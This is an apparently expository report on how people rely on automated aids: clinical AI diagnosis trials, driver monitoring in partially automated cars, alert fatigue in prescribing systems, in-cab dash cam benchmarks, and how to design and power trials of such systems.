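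The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians either to see the AI's analysis first or to give their own answer before seeing it.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources, no AI | 75 percent | Not compared |
| Physician answers first, then AI | 82 percent | 688 seconds |
| AI answers first, then physician | 85 percent | 631 seconds |

The AI alone averaged 87 percent. Both groups did significantly better than physicians without AI, but the scores without AI are from the physician-first group's answers before they saw the AI's, so part of that group's improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. After the second look, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

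Answering first brought no benefit in this trial, although it is meant to protect people from bad advice. The 3-point difference in overall scores could be due to chance, but physicians who answered first scored significantly worse, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so physicians who kept their own opinion often did worse as a result. Because the trial used the AI's genuine answers, without planted errors, it is better evidence of the harm from answering first than of the protection.

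That protection has to be large to outweigh the points lost when the advice is right. Suppose answering first lowers scores by 3 points in those cases, and 10 percent of the advice is wrong. Answering first then raises the average score only if it saves more than 27 points per case with wrong advice (3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1). In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice seems to have lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points, so answering first would have to prevent nearly all of that loss. A hospital might still want doctors to answer first where a single mistake could kill someone, since the average gives fatal mistakes no extra weight.

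The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the physician went first, but 3 percent of the time when the AI did. A second opinion influenced by the first is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. A designer could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, then giving it both its analysis and that answer for the critique.

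Answering first also took about a minute longer per case. That difference could be due to chance, but it rose to a statistically significant 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would lose about half an hour. All six were in the group told to answer first, and their lapses included pasting the case into the AI without an answer of their own. They may have misunderstood the instructions, but busy clinicians who find the extra step annoying could easily do the same.

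### Keeping drivers involved

Some partially automated cars have shared steering, also called cooperative steering, which lets the driver move to one side of the lane without switching off the lane centring. In others, turning the wheel stops the steering support, so a driver who wants more room beside a truck must take over, then either turn the system on again or wait for it to resume.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford and Nissan systems had shared steering, while the Tesla and General Motors systems did not. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel. The table compares the answers of owners with and without shared steering.

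| Situation in the video | Would steer to one side | Would keep their hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36 percent more likely | Similar |
| Passing a pickup and trailer at the edge of the next lane | 26 percent more likely | 40 percent less likely |
| Passing a pickup and trailer that had been weaving | 29 percent more likely | 48 percent less likely |

The drivers were responding to videos, and they may not do what they said they would. They also weren't randomly assigned their cars, so Tesla owners may differ from Nissan owners in ways unrelated to steering. Hands-free driving is unlikely to explain the difference, because each group included one brand that allowed it and one that didn't.

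Owners' beliefs don't explain the difference well. In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2025), the published version of the survey, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues found that most owners of every brand thought their system had shared steering. Drivers may instead have formed a habit. Someone whose system switches off whenever they steer could learn to leave the wheel alone without noticing why. A carmaker could test this by giving randomly chosen owners of the same model a software update that allows shared steering.

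The NTSB cites research on shared steering by Fuchs and colleagues, in which drivers were more engaged when they could override the system with less force, but the car stayed less precisely in the centre of the lane. This imprecision may be useful because the driver can feel that the system needs help. The NTSB adds that this benefit is limited to hands-on systems. BlueCruise also has shared steering, but neither driver in the two fatal crashes was using that feature.

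A monitor can discourage short, repeated lapses by adding up glances away from the road instead of timing each one separately. In the San Antonio crash, brief looks at the road kept restarting the timer. None of the driver's looks at the screen in the last five seconds lasted more than 1.6 seconds, so cutting the limit from five seconds to three would not have triggered a warning for any of them.

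Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, uses both kinds of limit. According to the NTSB, its tests require a warning when a driver looks away for more than three seconds at once, or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. If a driver repeatedly looked at a phone for 1.5 seconds and then at the road for 0.5, a five-second timer would never go off, but the looks away would add up to 10 seconds after about 13 seconds.

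Drivers could learn to satisfy this monitor as well. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for two would set off neither warning, despite looking away 59 percent of the time. But a driver who looks at the road for two seconds is much more likely to notice a stopped car than one who looks for half a second.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* sets a looser standard. A system should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of detecting that the driver isn't watching the road or isn't ready to steer. A car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres in that time. Within 20 seconds, the system should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow the car. The institute also found that a BMW system did not react when something covered the camera or the driver's face.

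Attention monitors don't stop drivers from choosing to go faster. To address that, a carmaker can make a convenience feature work only when a safeguard is on. IIHS's rating protocol, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), says that partial automation should not work when the driver's seat belt is unfastened or automatic braking is off. The NTSB has asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to make its speed-limiting cruise control allow less speeding.

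Making a popular feature available only when a safeguard is on gives drivers a reason to accept safeguards they might otherwise avoid. FIA European Bureau's *Expert study on ADAS and DCAS* (2026) surveyed more than 13,500 members of European motoring clubs. They widely trusted and used adaptive cruise control, but many considered lane keeping and speed assistance less reliable and used them less often. If adaptive cruise control works only with speed assistance on, more drivers may leave speed assistance on.

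Training is cheaper than new equipment, but its effects are less certain. A Department for Transport review describes a simulator experiment by Itoh and colleagues in which drivers who had learned about the car's display first took over faster. The review also cites DeGuzman and Donmez, who argue that drivers can't remember every situation that a system handles badly. They recommend teaching people that the system makes mistakes and that catching them is the driver's job. This seems more realistic than teaching a long list of exceptions, though drivers taught this way may still stop watching after a few uneventful weeks.

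### Why people ignore alerts

Alert fatigue sets in when people stop responding to warnings because most of them turn out not to matter. Even an accurate system can cause it if danger is rare. Suppose one situation in 100 is dangerous. A system catches 95 percent of the dangerous situations, but also sounds an alert in 5 percent of the safe ones. In 10,000 situations, it gives 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only 16 percent of its alerts are true. In general:

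share of alerts that are true = (p × d) ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of situations that are dangerous, d is the share of dangers the system catches, and f is the share of safe situations in which it sounds a false alarm. The table shows what happens when each changes.

| System | Alerts in 10,000 situations | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95 percent, 5 percent false alarms | 590 | 16 percent |
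| Catches every danger, 5 percent false alarms | 595 | 17 percent |
| Catches 95 percent, 1 percent false alarms | 194 | 49 percent |
| Catches 80 percent, 1 percent false alarms | 179 | 45 percent |
| Original system, but danger is ten times rarer | 509 | 2 percent |

Cutting false alarms makes alerts much more believable, while catching the last few dangers barely helps. Designers often have to miss more dangers to cut false alarms, but this may be worthwhile. If people act on half of the original system's alerts, they respond to about 48 of the 100 dangers. If they act on 90 percent of the alerts from the system that catches only 80 dangers, they respond to 72. These response rates are invented, but an operator can measure the real ones.

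Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing alerts, most of which use fixed rules. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 such warnings (92 percent) in 2020.

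A physician who overrides a warning may still have heeded it. The most common reasons physicians gave in Medina were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). They may have taken the advice and kept the drug, or just clicked the quickest acceptable answer. The hospital could find out by checking whether the monitoring took place.

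Some overrides are also correct. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians became more likely to override a warning about certain painkillers with each additional alert. But many of the alerts concerned repeat prescriptions, and a clinician has good reason to continue a drug the patient already takes without trouble. The researchers suggest letting clinicians silence a repeated alert for a year. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

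The evidence that the number of alerts causes the problem is weaker than it appears from these figures. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. However, nurses on busier wards may get more alerts and also have less time to read them.

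Possible remedies include interrupting people only for the most serious alerts, asking them to justify overriding those alerts, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular clinician always dismisses. According to the 2026 review, researchers have shown that each is feasible, but only at single sites. Suppressing alerts worries me most when the alerts are serious, because software that learns from a clinician's habits could also learn to hide the warnings that the clinician wrongly ignores.

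The drug-event review reports that clinicians at one large medical centre received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75 percent fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version better. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, they would make up a third of the remaining 12.

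Tests of in-cab cameras often leave out false alarms. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, Camden, Soccolich and colleagues (2023) compared three companies' cameras on a test track at Virginia Tech. Motive, one of the companies, paid for the study. One driver repeated each unsafe behaviour about 39 times, by day, at twilight and at night.

| Behaviour | Motive alerts | Samsara alerts | Lytx alerts |
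|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld phone call | 95 percent | 38 percent | 28 percent |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 53 percent | 15 percent | 8 percent |
| Following too closely | 67 percent | 18 percent | 28 percent |

The test counted only what each camera caught, so a camera that beeped constantly would have scored 100 percent on every row. Camden and colleagues did not assess false alerts in depth, so we can't tell from the results which camera's alerts drivers would learn to ignore soonest. Lytx had switched off its alert for rolling through stop signs for all customers because it gave too many false alarms. That may have been a sensible decision, but the test gave no credit for it. Samsara's seat belt alert scored zero because nobody had properly enabled it.

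Motive's use of such benchmarks led to a legal dispute. Transport Topics' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case* reports that an arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million in damages. Motive's *AI Dashcam* page now carries a statement that its claims to be three to four times more successful, accurate and speedy than Samsara were "literally false". The arbitration was confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the arbitrator faulted the tests themselves and how much the advertising.

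The sponsor chose which behaviours to test in VTTI's *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025), a later Virginia Tech study of Nauto's camera. In a heavy truck, the camera gave an alert every time the driver used a phone, but only half the time when the driver followed too closely. In a lighter vehicle at night, it gave no warning of a pedestrian target unless the driver was also texting. Neither Virginia Tech study tested whether the alerts changed how people drive.

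### Reviewing events after the trip

An AI coach can wait until the driver has parked to discuss events that don't need an instant response, which leaves fewer alarms in the cab. Urgent and informative warnings had opposite effects, perhaps because drivers had no time to learn from the urgent ones. If so, reviewing the remaining alarms after the drive may also help. The coach could show the driver the half-minute before the alarm and ask what they might have done earlier.

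The NIOSH trial supports this only indirectly. Coaching did more than warning lights alone, but those lights did not warn of a collision. A direct test would give all drivers the same collision alarm and randomly assign half of them to receive a review after each serious event.

Review also depends on the camera saving the event. In the three-camera test, Lytx's camera sounded an alert for 11 of 39 phone calls, but only two of those calls appeared on the dashboard that managers use. Samsara's sounded for 15 and saved seven, while Motive's sounded for 37 and saved them all. The companies set different rules for what to save, and some may wait until a driver repeats the behaviour. A fleet manager who doesn't know the rule could wrongly take an empty dashboard as evidence of good driving.

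### How many crashes does a test need?

The most convincing test of a coach would show whether crashes fall, but crashes are rare. Suppose half of a fleet gets a coach that cuts crashes by 20 percent, and both halves drive the same distance. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The number of crashes they need across both halves is about:

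crashes = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]²

Here r is the crash rate with the coach divided by the rate without it, or 0.8. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The result is 7.84 × 81, or about 635 crashes. At one crash per million miles without the coach, the fleet would have to drive roughly 700 million miles (1.1 billion km). About 7,000 trucks would cover that distance in a year if each drove 100,000 miles.

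Smaller effects take far more data to detect. A 50 percent cut takes about 71 crashes, but a 10 percent cut takes about 2,800. Measuring an offset is harder still. Suppose engineers expect a 20 percent cut and the true cut is 15 percent, an offset of 0.25. Even if the engineers' figure is exactly right, distinguishing the two reliably takes about 8,600 crashes and more than 9 billion miles, by a similar calculation.

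These figures assume crashes occur independently. Drivers at the same depot share roads, managers and weather, so a test that assigns whole depots to the coach needs more data. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of drivers per depot and ρ measures how alike drivers at the same depot are. With 50 drivers per depot and a ρ of 0.02, the sample has to nearly double.

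Developers therefore use proxy measures, such as hard braking. If drivers brake hard once every 1,000 miles, seven trucks would produce about 635 hard-braking events in a year. A few drivers may account for many of them, so a real test would need more than seven trucks, but still far fewer than 7,000. However, a fall in hard braking may not mean a matching fall in crashes.

Researchers can often measure mistakes directly in clinics, because mistakes there are more common than crashes. They would need to review about 940 visits in each group to detect a fall in diagnostic errors from 35 to 29 percent of visits, such as the one in the first Kenyan study. This figure does not correct for each clinician seeing many patients.

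### A test that an operator could run

A company with a few hundred drivers can't measure crashes reliably, but it can test whether a coach changes behaviour and whether the change lasts. One workable plan is to divide its depots randomly into four groups and stagger the start of coaching. In the table, "Silent" means the system records but gives no feedback.

| Depots | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
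|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Silent | On | On | On | Silent |
| Group B | Silent | Silent | On | On | On |
| Group C | Silent | Silent | Silent | On | On |
| Group D | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

From month 4, some depots have the coach and others don't, so the operator is less likely to mistake the effects of a mild winter or a new delivery contract for an effect of the coach. Group D gets the coach after the test. Comparing groups A and D in the last three months shows how much of the coach's effect remains after its removal, which is the test of learning described in the previous section. Operators should test the removal of automatic braking in a simulator, not on public roads.

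The company can also use the silent months to estimate the expected benefit for the offset formula. Suppose the cameras record 200 near-crashes during this period, and reviewers judge that an alarm would have prevented 80 of them. The expected reduction is 40 percent. If near-crashes then fall by only 25 percent with the alarm on, the offset is 1 − 25/40, or about 0.38. The reviewers' judgements can be disputed, so the company should collect them before anyone sees the later results.

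The company also needs to record behaviour that the coach doesn't score. If the coach penalises hard braking, reviewers could watch video from random moments and note phone use, following distance and where the driver is looking. The reviewers shouldn't know which depots have the coach. Similarly, a hospital might measure how long radiologists look at scans that the software has passed.

How far people drive, and in what conditions, matters as much as their driving style. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles in clear weather and four in snow, and does 5 percent of its driving in snow, for an overall rate of 1.15. A collision alarm then cuts both rates by 20 percent, but dispatchers trust the alarm and let snow driving rise to 15 percent. The overall rate becomes 1.16, so the fleet has lost the whole benefit of the alarm.

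Adjusting the crash rate for weather would show a 20 percent improvement. That figure correctly describes the alarm's effect on a given road, but it hides how dispatchers respond to the alarm. The company should report the crash rate both with and without the adjustment. Hospitals should likewise report their results with and without adjusting for how ill their patients are, and flying schools with and without adjusting for which flights pilots choose to make.

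Testers can plant errors in the AI's advice to see what people do when it fails. A hospital can mix wrong suggestions into stored cases, where they can't harm a patient, and an airline or a haulage company can use a simulator. The errors should be rare, or people will start to expect them. If one case in 20 contains an error, 1,000 cases provide 50 errors. If people catch half of these, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36 to 64 percent. Some participants should see the same cases without the AI, for comparison.

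Finally, the test has to continue after the novelty wears off. The Department for Transport found that many studies of partial automation involved a single drive or a short period of use, often with a researcher present and instructions about when to use the system. Few of those studies could show how behaviour changes as people get used to the system. In the plan above, group A uses the coach for nine months, which is long enough to reveal a gradual increase in speeding or loss of interest in the scores.

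### What current rules require

European rules on driver monitoring are stricter than American ones. The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, according to the NTSB. These systems must track the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation. *Advances in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving technologies* (Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis, 2026) lists automatic braking, lane keeping and speed assistance among the other features that EU law requires. Carmakers have to pass Euro NCAP's voluntary tests only if they want a top rating.

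The United States has no performance standard for driver monitors. In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances, distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it, and warn the driver in more than one way. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation's maximum speed, accompanying safeguards, and designs that keep drivers involved. The NTSB can only recommend these changes, and NHTSA is still researching how to test the monitors.

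The EU and the US also differ on crash records. EU law requires a car's data recorder to store which safety systems were active in the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to consider recording partial automation data but dropped the plan in 2025, and the NTSB has asked the agency to require such records. Without them, investigators may not be able to tell whether partial automation was on, and researchers can't compare crash rates with it on and off.

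A car can pass every test before sale and still make its drivers less careful over the following year. Sekadakis and colleagues report that the EU has no union-wide system for monitoring how driver assistance performs once cars are on the road, and call for one.

Medical software faces more scrutiny after sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep collecting and reviewing data on their products in use. The AI Act adds a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems. Once its rules for medical devices take effect, it will also require hospitals to monitor how those systems operate. These duties centre on how well the product works, so a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists search less carefully when using it will probably have to run its own test.
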